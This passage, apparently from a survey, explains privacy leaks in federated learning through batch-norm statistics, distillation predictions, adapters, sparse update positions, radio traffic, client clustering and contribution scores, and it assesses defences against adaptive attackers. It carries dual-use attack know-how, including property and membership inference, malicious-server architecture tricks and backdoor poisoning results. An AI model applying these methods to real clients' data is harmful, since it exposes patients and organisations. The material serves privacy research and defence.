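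### Normalisation statistics

During training, batch normalisation relies on the current batch's mean and variance for each channel, the output of one filter. A finished model may have to process one image at a time, so the software also keeps a running mean and variance for later use. Clients often send these along with their weights. The usual rule after each training step is:

new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

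The server sent out the old value and receives the new one, so it can solve for the rest:

batch mean = 10 × new running mean − 9 × old running mean

Nine-tenths of each running value a client returns is the server's own broadcast, and the remaining tenth comes from the client's batch. If a channel's running mean moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch had a mean of (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.8. The same calculation, with a small correction, recovers the variance. Earlier attacks had used the running values without removing the server's share. Valadi and colleagues used the exact batch values to improve gradient matching, by requiring the guessed images to produce the same statistics. The gain was small. On the more vulnerable version of ResNet-18, the similarity score rose from 0.030 to 0.054, where 1 means identical images.

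Property inference may benefit more, although Valadi and colleagues did not test this. Gradients shrink as the model's errors shrink, but a channel's mean depends only on the features, so it stays informative. If Hospital B's portable scanner produces brighter X-rays than other scanners, a filter that responds to brightness will have a higher mean at Hospital B in every round.

The recovery is exact only for a single local step, but a lasting trait of this kind remains detectable after more steps. After ten steps, the server's old value still makes up 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the new one. Subtracting that part leaves a weighted average over ten batches, which describes the hospital's data better than one batch would.

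The server needs only the average of these statistics, so clients can include them in secure aggregation. *SAFE* (2026), a method for training brain-computer interfaces, avoids sending them by calculating the mean and variance from each batch, in testing as well as in training. An attacker can still estimate the missing values from similar images. Valadi and colleagues did this and got a similarity score of 0.040, though they had picked the images that gave the best result. Models with layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, have no running statistics to share.

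Clients can also leak information through messages sent before training starts. Clients whose data have different scales may want to normalise their inputs in the same way. In one scheme that *Bridging Local and Federated Data Normalization in Federated Learning* (2025) evaluates, each client shares the minimum and maximum of every feature. These values come from individual records, so a hospital that reports a maximum age of 104 discloses that it has a patient of that age, whom local people could probably name. Normalising by mean and standard deviation is safer, because the server can calculate both from sums over all clients, and secure aggregation can hide each client's contribution.

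### Predictions on public data

In federated distillation, each client runs its own model on the same public examples and sends the server its predictions instead of model updates. The server combines the predictions, and the clients train their models to imitate the result. This seems more private than FedAvg because the server never receives a client's model.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) showed in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* that a client's predictions on public data reveal which classes its private data contain. When a model is unsure, it gives more probability to the classes it has seen most. A model trained on many cats and trucks gave photographs of horses an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". The server can therefore choose equally many public examples of each class and average the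 client's predictions. With ten classes, a perfect model would give each class an average of 10%, and a client's departures from 10% approximate the label mix of its private data.

The table shows results for one distillation method, DS-FL, with ten clients and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The second and third columns give the largest error in any class's inferred share, averaged over clients. The last column gives the share of members that a separate membership test identified at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

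| How the classes were split between clients | Largest error of the attack | Largest error of a random guess | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly | 3 points | 13 points | 35.8% |
| Unevenly | 11 points | 20 points | 29.3% |
| Very unevenly | 16 points | 57 points | 12.9% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the label attack works better on clients with an even mix of classes. Its errors are smaller for those clients, but guessing 10% for every class would also be nearly right. The attack adds the most knowledge about clients with very uneven data, for whom that guess is least accurate.

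For the membership test, the server adds the candidate record to the public examples and notes how confident the client's model is on it. To estimate how confident a similar model would be without having trained on the record, the server trains 32 models to imitate the client's predictions on the other public examples. These models learn the client's general behaviour but little of what its model memorised about single records, so a large gap between their confidence and the client's suggests that the record is a member of the client's training data. The test's success depends heavily on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it found under 2% of members with DS-FL at the same false-alarm rate, barely better than chance.

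Shi and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because the protocol allows it to choose the public examples, but planting a record to see how the client reacts is closer to an active attack. Clients could refuse to make predictions for records they hold, but the server can query slightly altered copies instead, and it still found about 4% of members that way.

Adding noise during local training weakens the membership test but makes the models much less accurate. The lowest noise level that Shi and colleagues tried cut the share of members found from 15.8% to 2.9%, and the models' average accuracy from 59% to 49%. The inferred label mix stayed fairly close to the truth even at the highest noise level, when accuracy had dropped to 21%. This is to be expected, because the noise hides the effect of single records and the label mix describes all of them together. Where the server only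 averages the predictions, as in the simplest methods, clients could use secure aggregation to hide their individual predictions. Methods that compare clients' predictions to filter out bad ones would need a more elaborate protocol.

### Adapters on image models

A LoRA adapter represents the change to a frozen table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A client that sends only the adapter's gradient gives an attacker far fewer equations for working out the client's data.

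Earlier attacks used the adapters of language models to recover words and test membership. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They found that, with adapters, several images fit the observed gradient about equally well, and some had the right patches in the wrong places. The model identifies a patch's position from its positional embedding, a list of numbers for each position, which is frozen in ordinary adapter training and has no gradient.

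In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server prescribes an architecture with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The attacker uses the gradients of these embeddings to learn how the image patches were arranged. Adding this to an existing attack that searches an image generator's outputs made the squared error of the reconstructions roughly six to fifteen times smaller on three datasets. The main tests favoured the attacker, with one image per batch, one local step, and a generator trained on images similar to the client's. They report that gains persisted with larger batches and under FedAvg.

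They also describe the server as honest-but-curious, since it declares the architecture openly and doesn't change the clients' training procedure. But it chooses that architecture to expose more information, which makes it an active adversary in the sense used here. Clients would have trouble noticing the attack, because the extra embeddings also improve the model's accuracy and add almost no computation. A detector like the one in *Hear No Evil* (2025), which checks the weights for signs of tampering before training begins, might find nothing. Clients can prevent this particular attack by keeping the positional embeddings frozen.

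A finished adapter also leaks information about its training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested whether attacks could identify the data used to fine-tune language models with adapters, and reached an AUC of 0.775 under settings chosen to limit memorisation. The attacks compare the tuned model with the public model it started from. The study did not involve federated learning, but every participant in a federation has both models.

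### Neural fields

A neural field is a small network that stores one signal. For a photograph, it takes a position as input and returns the colour there. For a three-dimensional object, it can produce a view from any angle. *FedMeNF* trains a shared network across clients to adapt quickly, so users who start from it can get a good model of an object faster from only a few photographs.

If a client trains the shared network on a few photographs of one car, the network learns to reproduce that car. The server can then prompt the client's network to generate a picture, without gradient matching. In tests with 50 clients, a server inspected the networks of ten. With a standard training method, it could tell whether a given photograph was in a client's training data 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the type of car correctly for 49% of the pictures. This result is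 modest, since guessing would give 33% if the three types were equally common, and it is based on about 40 pictures of ten cars.

*FedMeNF* reduces this leakage by changing the clients' training objective. Ordinary training rewards a network both for already fitting the client's car and for being able to fit it after a few more steps, and *FedMeNF* subtracts most of the first reward. The squared error of the server's pictures rose nearly sixfold, while the quality that clients obtained for a new car did not fall. The accuracy of the car-type attack fell to 29%, and that of the membership test fell to 56% with a version that adjusts the subtraction automatically.

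According to the paper, the network that clients send no longer contains information about their data if they subtract the first reward completely. This claim is too strong, because the derivation is an approximation and the term that remains depends on how gradients from the client's own photographs align with each other.

### Which positions a compressed update keeps

To save bandwidth, clients often send only the largest entries of an update, a method called top-k sparsification. They must also send each entry's position so that the server knows which weight to change. *Private Read-Update-Write with Controllable Information Leakage for Storage-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) points out that these positions, like the values, reveal information about the client's data.

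*OLIVE* (2022) showed that sparse updates can leak information even when the server adds them up inside secure hardware, which keeps its memory encrypted from the machine's owner. The owner may still be able to observe which memory addresses the program uses. When clients send complete updates, the program visits every address in the same order whatever the data. When they send sparse updates, it writes only to the addresses of the entries they kept, so the owner could learn which entries each client kept.

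In each round of the attack, the server uses public test data sorted by label to calculate which positions in an update would hold the largest values for each label. It then compares these with the positions it observed for a client. Suppose the client kept positions 3, 8, 11 and 20. The largest values would be at positions 3, 8, 11 and 25 for "tumour", and at 3, 14, 19 and 25 for "no tumour". The client's list and the "tumour" list contain five different positions, three of which are in both. The client's list and the "no tumour" list contain seven, with only one in both, so the client probably has tumour images.

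In simulations with 1,000 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round, three rounds were usually enough for the attacker to identify one label that a client held. Identifying the exact set was harder when clients held more labels. Stronger compression helped the attacker because the few remaining positions are the most characteristic. With 100 classes and two labels per client, the attack succeeded almost every time when clients kept 0.3% of the entries, a ratio that *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) cites as an example from practice. The attack also worked when the server could see only which block of 16 weights the program accessed, which is about what known attacks on such hardware reveal.

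Rounding the values does not prevent the leak, because the positions stay the same. Choosing positions at random does, because they are then unrelated to the data. Otherwise, the program's memory accesses must not depend on its input. *OLIVE* adds a zero entry for every position and sorts all the entries by position, using a method that always compares the same places in the list. It then makes one pass through the list to add up neighbours with the same position, and sorts again to separate the totals from the leftover entries. The sum is unchanged, and the method was about ten times faster than touching every address for every entry.

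Hiding the addresses leaves other weaknesses in the hardware. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) notes that attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown can read memory inside the protected area, so hardware-based aggregation is vulnerable because it handles unencrypted updates there. The alternative is to split each update between servers. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* does this for sparse updates, combining secret sharing with differential privacy.

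Downloads can leak in the same way. A recommendation model has a huge table with a row for each product or video, and a phone can fetch only the rows it needs. The rows it requests show what the user has looked at, even before any training. The system in *Practical Federated Recommendation Model Learning Using ORAM with Controlled Privacy* (2025) hides these requests with oblivious memory, which moves data around so that the addresses accessed don't reveal which rows the user requested.

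### Dataset sizes and accept bits

The record counts that clients report for FedAvg's weighted average can themselves be sensitive. For a clinic that treats one rare disease, the count is its number of patients. If it rises from 212 to 213 between rounds, an observer who knows of a recent visitor can guess who was added. If clients don't mask their counts, the federation can avoid collecting them by weighting all clients equally, but this gives small clients more influence than their data justifies.

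Defenses against sabotage can also leak information. The server checks each update and rejects those that look suspicious, and each decision gives one bit of information about the client. An honest client with unusual data may send a large or oddly directed update and fail the check, so the decision can expose clients whose data the model fits poorly.

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, measured this in the oilfield intrusion detector whose sites split their updates between two servers. The servers jointly compare each update with one they compute on a small trusted dataset. They accept the update if its size is within a certain multiple of the trusted update's size and its direction is not too different, and they learn only the result.

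| Size limit | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from the most typical third of sites | Accepted from the most unusual third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| 2.5 times | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| 3.5 times | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The correlation between how often a site passed and how unusual its data were was −0.52 at the tightest limit and −0.04 (±0.25) at the loosest. That margin is too wide to rule out a weak link, but a decision that is almost always "accept" can't reveal much. When the servers reject 0.9% of updates, 30 rounds of decisions reveal at most about 2 bits per site on average, compared with almost 30 bits when they reject 43.5%.

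The loose limit also gave a slightly more accurate model, but it lets larger malicious updates through. A planted backdoor, magnified threefold, still worked on 87% of the attack traffic it was meant to disguise. Shrinking accepted updates to a fixed size reduced this to 5% without rejecting any site. A protocol can also keep secret which updates it accepts and reveal only the final sum, but Aljumaily and colleagues chose to publish these decisions so that each site can check whether its update counted.

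### Radio traffic

Someone with a radio receiver can learn about a federation without taking part in it. A 5G network encrypts a phone's data, but the base station sends unencrypted announcements of which device may transmit next and how much. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) recorded these announcements on a test network with three clients. Each round of training has a recognisable pattern, with a burst of traffic as the model arrives, near silence while the client computes, and another burst as the update goes out. The size of the bursts depends on the number of weights, and the length of the silence depends on how much computation each step takes.

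A classifier used these patterns to identify the model's family, such as convolutional network or transformer, with an F1 score of 0.93 averaged over the families. An earlier study, FLARE, had distinguished two families from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. Knowing the family reveals nothing directly about the data, but some architectures are much easier to attack than others, so an outsider can use this knowledge to choose a target and a method. The server and the clients already know the architecture.

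Timing could also reveal the size of a client's dataset. If every client makes the same number of passes over its data, a longer gap between messages means more records, so an observer who knows the model and the device might estimate the number of records even when the client masks it. Shuvo and colleagues did not test this, but they could distinguish model families with similar numbers of weights by timing alone. Padding all updates to the same length would therefore not be enough to prevent leakage. Clients would also have to send on a fixed schedule, which would make fast devices wait for slow ones.

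## When the same signal is used on purpose

Federation operators often have good reasons to compare clients' updates. Hospitals with very different patients may need different models, and a client that sends harmful updates can ruin the shared model. Methods for grouping, paying or excluding clients work because an update depends on the client's data, which is also why updates leak information about that data.

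### Grouping clients with similar data

A single model can't always suit every client. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns which faces people find attractive. If half the users like glasses and the other half dislike them, no shared model can be right for both groups.

Their method first trains one model in the usual way until the combined update is close to zero. If the individual updates are also close to zero, the model suits everyone. If they are still large, the clients are pulling the model in different directions, and the server splits them into two groups by the direction of their updates. Suppose four phones with equally many records send these updates for two weights:

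| Phone | Update | Cosine similarity to phone 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, −0.2) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.99 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −1.00 |

The average is (0, 0), so training has stalled even though the model suits none of the phones. The server uses the similarities to put phones 1 and 2 in one group and phones 3 and 4 in the other. Each group then trains its own model, and the server can split either group again later. In simulations with more than ten kinds of data, the method grouped clients correctly almost every time, even when updates were only 100 numbers long.

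The server gets groups without names, but it can often work out what their members have in common. Sattler and colleagues also give the example of a keyboard model, where teenagers and elderly people write different messages. An operator who knows the ages of a few users in a group can guess the ages of the rest. A client alone in a group is more exposed, because the group's model learns only from that client's data. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as a substantial privacy risk.

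### Scoring contributions

Companies that train a model together may want to share the rewards according to what each contributed. The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the joint model's accuracy minus its accuracy without a given client's update. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average improvement a client brings when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the clients could have joined.

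Suppose a model is 50% accurate before training, 70% after training on Hospital A's data alone, 70% on B's alone and 60% on C's alone. A and B hold the same kind of X-rays, so training on both still gives 70%, while adding C to either or both gives 80%. Leave-one-out gives C 10 points and A and B none, because A and B can each replace the other. The Shapley value averages each hospital's contribution over every order in which the hospitals could join. It gives each hospital 10 points, because C always adds 10, while A adds 20 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, and the same holds for B.

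The Shapley value requires a model for every possible subset of clients, and the server can't build these when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that leave-one-out still works, because each client can subtract its own update from the joint model. But each client then reports its own score and can lie about it. In their alternative, each client measures how much all the others contribute together without it, and a client's score comes only from the others' reports.

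The score itself reveals information about the client's data. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) uses the Shapley value as an indicator of data quality, so a low score may show that a hospital's records are badly kept.

Data quality can leak even if nobody agreed to any scoring. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, rank clients using only the shared model after each round and the list of participants. The server tests the model on a small dataset and applies three rules to everyone who took part in a round:

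- They gain a point if the model improved more than in the previous round.
- They lose a point if it improved less than in the following round.
- They lose a point if it got worse.

The researchers simulated poor data by replacing some clients' labels with random ones. After 100 rounds, the ranking agreed with the true order better than chance in all 12 settings, though the agreement was weaker when there were more clients. They call this leak "a bug, rather than a feature", but they also use it to improve training, find misbehaving clients and score contributions.

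### Rejecting harmful updates

In a poisoning attack, a client sends updates that damage the model. Several defences discard updates that differ from the rest. *Krum* keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values for each weight before averaging. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 for one weight, the ordinary average is −3.16. Without the highest and lowest values, it is 1.0.

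These defences need to see individual updates, so they generally don't work with secure aggregation. They can also mistake an unusual client for a saboteur, as the oilfield intrusion detector did when its size limit was tight. Sattler and colleagues treat saboteurs as another group of clients whose data do not fit the shared model. A server that compares only the direction of updates may therefore be unable to tell a saboteur from a clinic for a rare disease.

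Kerkouche and colleagues showed that a server can identify saboteurs even when it receives only sums of clients' updates. They used PROLIN, the method that finds clients holding a certain image. To train its classifier to detect sabotage, the server computes normal updates on its own data and then alters them. The tests had 5 saboteurs among 50 clients, who either reversed the sign of their updates or trained the model to make more errors. On two simple image datasets, PROLIN reached an F1 score of about 0.8 after 80 to 100 rounds. On a third dataset, an alternative that first separates the sums into whole updates found every client that trained for errors and made no false accusations, for a score of 1.0. Its score fell to 0.69 with 100 clients and 0.21 with 200.

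Saboteurs are easier to find than a particular image, because sabotage changes the whole update, while one image has less and less effect as training proceeds. Kerkouche and colleagues call the detection of saboteurs a positive result, since people who can't hide have less reason to attempt sabotage. They call the finding about images, which they obtained with the same method, a negative one. They also acknowledge that saboteurs who know the detector could evade it by making subtler changes in only some rounds.

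### Tracing who trained on watermarked text

Publishers sometimes watermark texts they license, for example with a slight preference for certain words or a set of invented facts. A language model trained on the texts picks up the watermark, so testing a federation's shared model can show that somebody used the texts, but not who.

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) identifies the client from sums of updates. For each client, the server requests the totals for two random groups, one that includes the client and one that does not, and subtracts the second from the first. It repeats this several times so that the other clients' updates roughly cancel. It then sends the estimated update to the publisher, who adds it to the shared model and tests for the watermark. The publisher also subtracts the shared model's own score, because that model already has the watermark from earlier rounds. Without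 this correction, the test wrongly flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients, even when it was run on their exact updates.

In the main tests, ten clients adapted a language model with three billion weights, and three of them used watermarked text. After five rounds, the method had flagged all three and no others, for two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates. It did worse when the clients' data were very different, as they often are between organisations. It then found only 67% of the clients that had used watermarked text, and in the most uneven setting it wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

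In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, the server receives 100 different sums of the same ten updates in every round. This gives it 100 equations for ten unknowns, so it can almost certainly calculate each update exactly. That contradicts their claim that the method preserves the privacy of secure aggregation because the server receives only sums. The bound they prove covers one estimate at a time and assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The publisher could run a property classifier on the estimates instead of the watermark test.

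### Why these uses conflict with privacy

All these methods depend on visible differences between clients' updates, which have to be hidden to protect privacy. The conflict is sharpest for clustering, where the server succeeds only if it sorts clients by their data. Some scores are also higher for clients that stand out. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023), for example, gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a different direction from the others', and these are also the clients an observer can most easily infer something about.

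An operator can't turn on secure aggregation and keep the usual defences against poisoning. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) consider it vital to detect and exclude adversaries, but note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that a server can inspect clients' updates only when no secure aggregation protects them. A method that restores enough detail to single out a saboteur or a licence violator usually also restores enough to single out an honest client with an unusual property.

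### Engineered leaks

Some participants make the differences larger on purpose. In the active attack by Melis and colleagues, a client also trains its copy of the model to recognise a property, so that other clients' later updates reveal that property more clearly. The attacker's messages look like those of any client with unusual data, so checking their format doesn't expose the attack. In a federation larger than the two-party one Melis and colleagues tested, averaging would dilute both the attacker's influence on the model and the victim's signal.

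A malicious server has much more power because it chooses the model that everyone trains. An update normally combines the contributions of many records, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of many clients' updates. The server can alter the weights so that a client's update exposes individual inputs. It can also make one client's update dominate the sum, which defeats secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. Kerkouche and colleagues note that some of these attacks need a large fully connected layer right after the input and others were designed for FedSGD only.

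Some researchers argue that active attacks are less likely in practice than passive ones because others can detect or prevent them, especially where clients risk their reputation. For a malicious server, this is plausible when a company runs the server for a few hospitals with their own security staff. It is less plausible when the clients are phones, whose owners never look at the model, and it assumes that someone has installed the checks. Cryptographic proofs can show that the server combined the updates correctly, but not that the architecture it chose is harmless. A server that prescribes trainable positional embeddings so that it can locate image patches would pass such a check.

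### Catching active attackers

A trusted server can also check its clients. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* describes an audit in which the server sends every client the same small batch of test data in each round and asks for a short fingerprint of the shared model's gradient on that batch. A client that has altered its copy of the model returns a different fingerprint. Honest clients' computers round numbers slightly differently, so the server accepts a mismatch in up to 5% of the fingerprint's blocks.

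The audit avoids the conflict between detection and privacy because honest clients should all return nearly the same answer, whatever data they hold. The server can therefore identify a client whose answer differs without learning anything about anyone's records.

The experiments used five clients, one or two of them attackers, and two active attacks that alter the model in order to extract information.

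| Attacker's behaviour | Attackers caught |
|---|---|
| Alters the model and answers from the altered copy | 48 of 48 |
| Alters one copy and answers from an untouched one | 0 of 48 |
| Only analyses the models it receives | None |

No honest client failed the fingerprint check, but an attacker can evade it by keeping a second copy of the model, which requires almost no extra resources. The audit also measures how long clients take to answer, because extra analysis might slow an attacker down. This timing signal was unreliable. Repeated runs with identical settings on one idle computer flagged between 0 and 4 of 16 honest clients.

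Nobody has tested the audit on the 2019 property attack. That attacker can answer the challenge before starting its extra training, so the audit would probably miss it. The audit also assumes an honest server, so it doesn't protect clients from a malicious one. Clients would need their own checks, such as examining the weights for signs of tampering before training.

### Telling a feature, an attack and a bug apart

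The same calculation can be a feature, an attack or a bug. For example, ranking hospitals by data quality is a feature if they have agreed to divide payments on that basis, an attack if the server ranks them secretly and sells the list to an insurer, and a bug if the ranking is an accidental, unwanted by-product of training. The difference depends on who benefits, who was told, and whether the information exceeds what the function needs.

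Suppose a health app trains a model on its users' phones, and the server groups the phones by the similarity of their updates. One group is mostly people with diabetes, who then get a model that works better for them. That benefit is a reason to call the grouping a feature. But the users agreed to help improve a model and probably don't know that the server has sorted them by illness. The operator also gains a list of likely diabetics, which has value outside the app.

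The app needs a model for each group but doesn't need to know who belongs to it. Each phone could download all the group models, choose the one that fits its data best, and send an update for that model and zeros for the others. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the sum of the updates for each group. This requires more communication, and the sum for a very small group would still reveal information about its members.

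*Patient Clustering Improves Efficiency of Federated Machine Learning* (Huang and Liu, 2019) describes a system that comes close to this case, tested on records from 50 American hospitals. The system groups intensive-care patients by the drugs they received, and the groups match diagnoses. For example, neurological illnesses are over-represented in one group, and lung and heart diseases in another. Each hospital sends the server its case mix, which is the number of its patients in each group. According to *Fed-BRDECS* (2026), such counts can expose a client's disease subpopulations, and adding noise may not hide them. The server uses the counts only to compute weighted averages, so secure aggregation could supply the totals without revealing any hospital's figures.

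By this test, the group models are an intended use of the signal, but the record of who belongs to which group is an unintended side effect. If the operator notices the pattern in that record and uses it for something the users never agreed to, that use is an attack. An operator who can't hide the groups has to decide whether the better model justifies the disclosure. In Huang and Liu's study, grouping raised the AUC for predicting deaths from 0.690 to 0.698 and cut training rounds from 101 to 75.

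## Which defences remove the leakage and which only disguise it

A client can alter its update before sending it, for instance by deleting small entries or adding random noise. Li and colleagues treat every such defence as one link in a chain:

property → data → gradient → released gradient → guess

The property influences which records the client holds, the records determine the gradient, the defence turns the gradient into what the client releases, and the attacker guesses the property from that. By the data processing inequality, no step can contain more information about the property than the step before it. A defence therefore works against every attacker only if it reduces the information about the property in the released gradient. Otherwise it only disguises the leakage. For example, if clients reversed the sign of every entry in the gradient, an attack built for ordinary gradients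 would fail, but an attacker who knew about the reversal could undo it.

### Attackers who know the defence

A static attacker trains a classifier on ordinary shadow gradients and applies it to defended ones. An adaptive attacker applies the same defence to the shadow gradients before training on them. The only extra thing this requires is knowledge of the defence, which a federation can hardly keep secret when every client runs the same software. An attacker can also estimate the defence's settings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CENSOR* that the share of zeros in an update shows how much the client deleted, and that the update's norm hints at any limit on its size.

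Li and colleagues compared several defences on their census test, in which the attacker tries to infer the gender shared by a batch of 16 people. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 68% of the time. In the table, ε measures privacy loss and falls as the noise grows.

| Defence | Attacker | Advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.94 | 98% |
| Pruning 99% of the entries | Static | 0 | no better than 68% |
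| Pruning 99% of the entries | Adaptive | 0.78 | 93% |
| Adversarial perturbation | Static | 0 | no better than 68% |
| Adversarial perturbation | Adaptive | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, ε = 96.9 per step | Uses max pooling | 0.0001 | 57% |
| Noise, ε = 96.9 per step | Uses principal components | 0.82 | 94% |
| 15 times more noise, ε = 6.46 per step | Uses principal components | 0.06 | 70% |

Pruning sets the smallest entries of an update to zero, but the values and positions of the remaining entries still depend on the property. SignSGD releases only the sign of each entry. It was the best defence in the study against the static attacker, whose advantage it reduced to zero without making the model less accurate, but it failed against the adaptive attacker. A client training a model with 50,000 weights still sends 50,000 signs, which can easily reveal a yes/no property.

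Adversarial perturbation made the attack perfect. The defender trains its own property classifier, then shifts each entry of the update by at most 0.005 in whichever direction misleads that classifier. The direction depends on the batch's true gender and is calculated without randomness, so the shifts form different patterns for batches of men and batches of women. An adaptive attacker learns to recognise these patterns, which are clearer than the original differences between the updates.

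Li and colleagues also tested a variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to the features inside the network during training. Static and adaptive attackers did about equally well against it, but the bottleneck never brought their advantage close to zero. It limits what the features reveal about the input, which does not guarantee that the gradient reveals less about the property.

### Sending less, or training differently

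In 2019, Melis and colleagues tried simpler measures on a classifier of student reviews. When the two parties training it shared only 10% of their gradient entries, the AUC for inferring whether an author came from Antwerp fell from 0.93 to 0.84. The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 for inferring the author's gender, and from 0.99 to 0.94 for inferring whether a review was truthful.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, made inference easier. When the share of units switched off rose from 10% to 90%, the AUC for the Antwerp question rose from 0.94 to 0.99, while the model's AUC on its own task fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Melis and colleagues suggest that dropout pushes the network towards more informative features and makes the participants' updates differ more.

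Limiting the vocabulary, so that rare words or places could not reveal that a text was in the training data, weakened membership inference but also made the model worse. On the location data, cutting the number of places from 30,000 to 3,000 lowered the attack's precision from 0.91 to 0.65. It also lowered the model's AUC for predicting gender from 0.64 to 0.51, so the attack became much weaker only when the model's predictions had fallen to about chance.

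### The noise must stop the best attacker

Unlike with the other defences, an attacker cannot undo random noise just by knowing the method. But how much noise is enough depends on the attacker. In Li and colleagues' experiments, noise at ε = 96.9 stopped an attacker who compressed gradients by max pooling, but hardly hindered one who used principal component analysis with 50 components.

This is probably because the two methods treat noise differently. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each block, and that number is often large only because of noise. A principal component is a weighted sum over all the entries, so independent noise partly cancels while a consistent difference between the groups adds up.

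With max pooling, the attacker's AUC was 0.30, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. A ranking that is reliably worse than chance still contains information, because an attacker who noticed the error could reverse the ranking.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) combined seven estimators into one membership inference attack in a genomics exercise organised by NIST, the US standards institute. The attack still detected members at ε = 200, where the performance of LiRA, a standard attack, collapsed. A defence that has been shown to stop only the standard attack may therefore be weaker than it appears.

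Some newer studies do test adaptive attackers. *United We Defend* (2026) presents a defence against membership inference in which clients cooperate, and reports that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked and attacked the combined model. The tests cover only membership inference on two datasets of small photographs, so they do not show whether the defence hides a property that all of a client's records share.

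### New defences aimed at reconstruction

Several recent defences aim to stop attackers from reconstructing images, and their designers measure success by how poor the reconstructions are. Poor reconstructions do not show that a defence also stops property inference, which needs far less information.

With *CENSOR*, a client hides its true gradient by sampling random updates perpendicular to it and sending one that still lowers the loss. The choice among these updates depends on the client's data. An attacker with a list of suspected records could also compute the gradient of each and look for the one that is exactly perpendicular to the released update.

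Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, argue that an update perpendicular to the gradient is also bad for training. They prove that such an update does not lower a convex loss, and report that an earlier defence of this kind seemed to work only because an error left its updates partly aligned with the gradient. Their method, NODE, keeps the gradient and adds noise only at right angles to it, so the angle between the true and released gradients is always the same.

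NODE has been tested on photographs and chest X-rays against five reconstruction attacks. It preserves the direction that training needs, but that direction also contains the signal of a property. Noise that is independent from round to round averages out when an attacker combines many rounds. NODE is therefore likely to delay property inference more than prevent it, although the noise could be strong enough to matter in a short training run.

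Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose HyperFL++ in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Each client keeps its classifier's weights and shares only a hypernetwork, a second network that generates most of those weights from a private list of numbers. They say this breaks the direct connection between the shared parameters and the data.

The updates still depend on the client's data, because the client trains the hypernetwork on it. As in a one-layer model, each entry in the gradient of the hypernetwork's last layer is an input to the layer times an error, which here is the gradient of a generated weight. If the private input is 0.5 and the gradients of three generated weights are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, the corresponding row is (0.1, −0.2, 0.3), which is the hidden gradient at half its size. HyperFL++ compresses this layer, so the server receives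 less than in the example, but an adaptive attacker could still train a property classifier on what the server receives.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy first limits how much any one contribution can matter by clipping, in which the client scales any update longer than a limit C down to length C. For example, the update (3, 4) has length 5, so with C = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Then the client or the server adds a random number to each entry, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation is C times a noise multiplier, σ.

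The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit. For every set S of possible outputs:

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without that unit's data. δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. Every round in which a unit takes part weakens the guarantee, so the ε for the whole training run is larger than the ε for one round.

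Adding noise limits how much information about the true gradient an update reveals. If the entries have an average square of P and the noise has standard deviation σ, each released entry contains at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits about the true gradient. With noise as large as the typical entry, that is half a bit, so a model with 100,000 weights could still release 50,000 bits. With noise 100 times as large, the limit for the whole model is about 7 bits. Like the bound on sums, this limit does not rule out leaking a yes/no property, which takes at most one bit.

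### One record or one client

The protection differential privacy gives depends on the unit it covers. Record-level differential privacy hides whether any one record was in the data, while client-level differential privacy hides a client's whole dataset.

Suppose a clinic's records are protected by record-level differential privacy with ε = 1, and 100 of them share a property, such as the patient being treated for addiction. Replacing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Removing the property from the data takes 100 replacements, which raises the maximum factor to e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³. The guarantee for the property is therefore ε = 100, which doesn't prevent an attacker from being practically certain whether the clinic's data has it.

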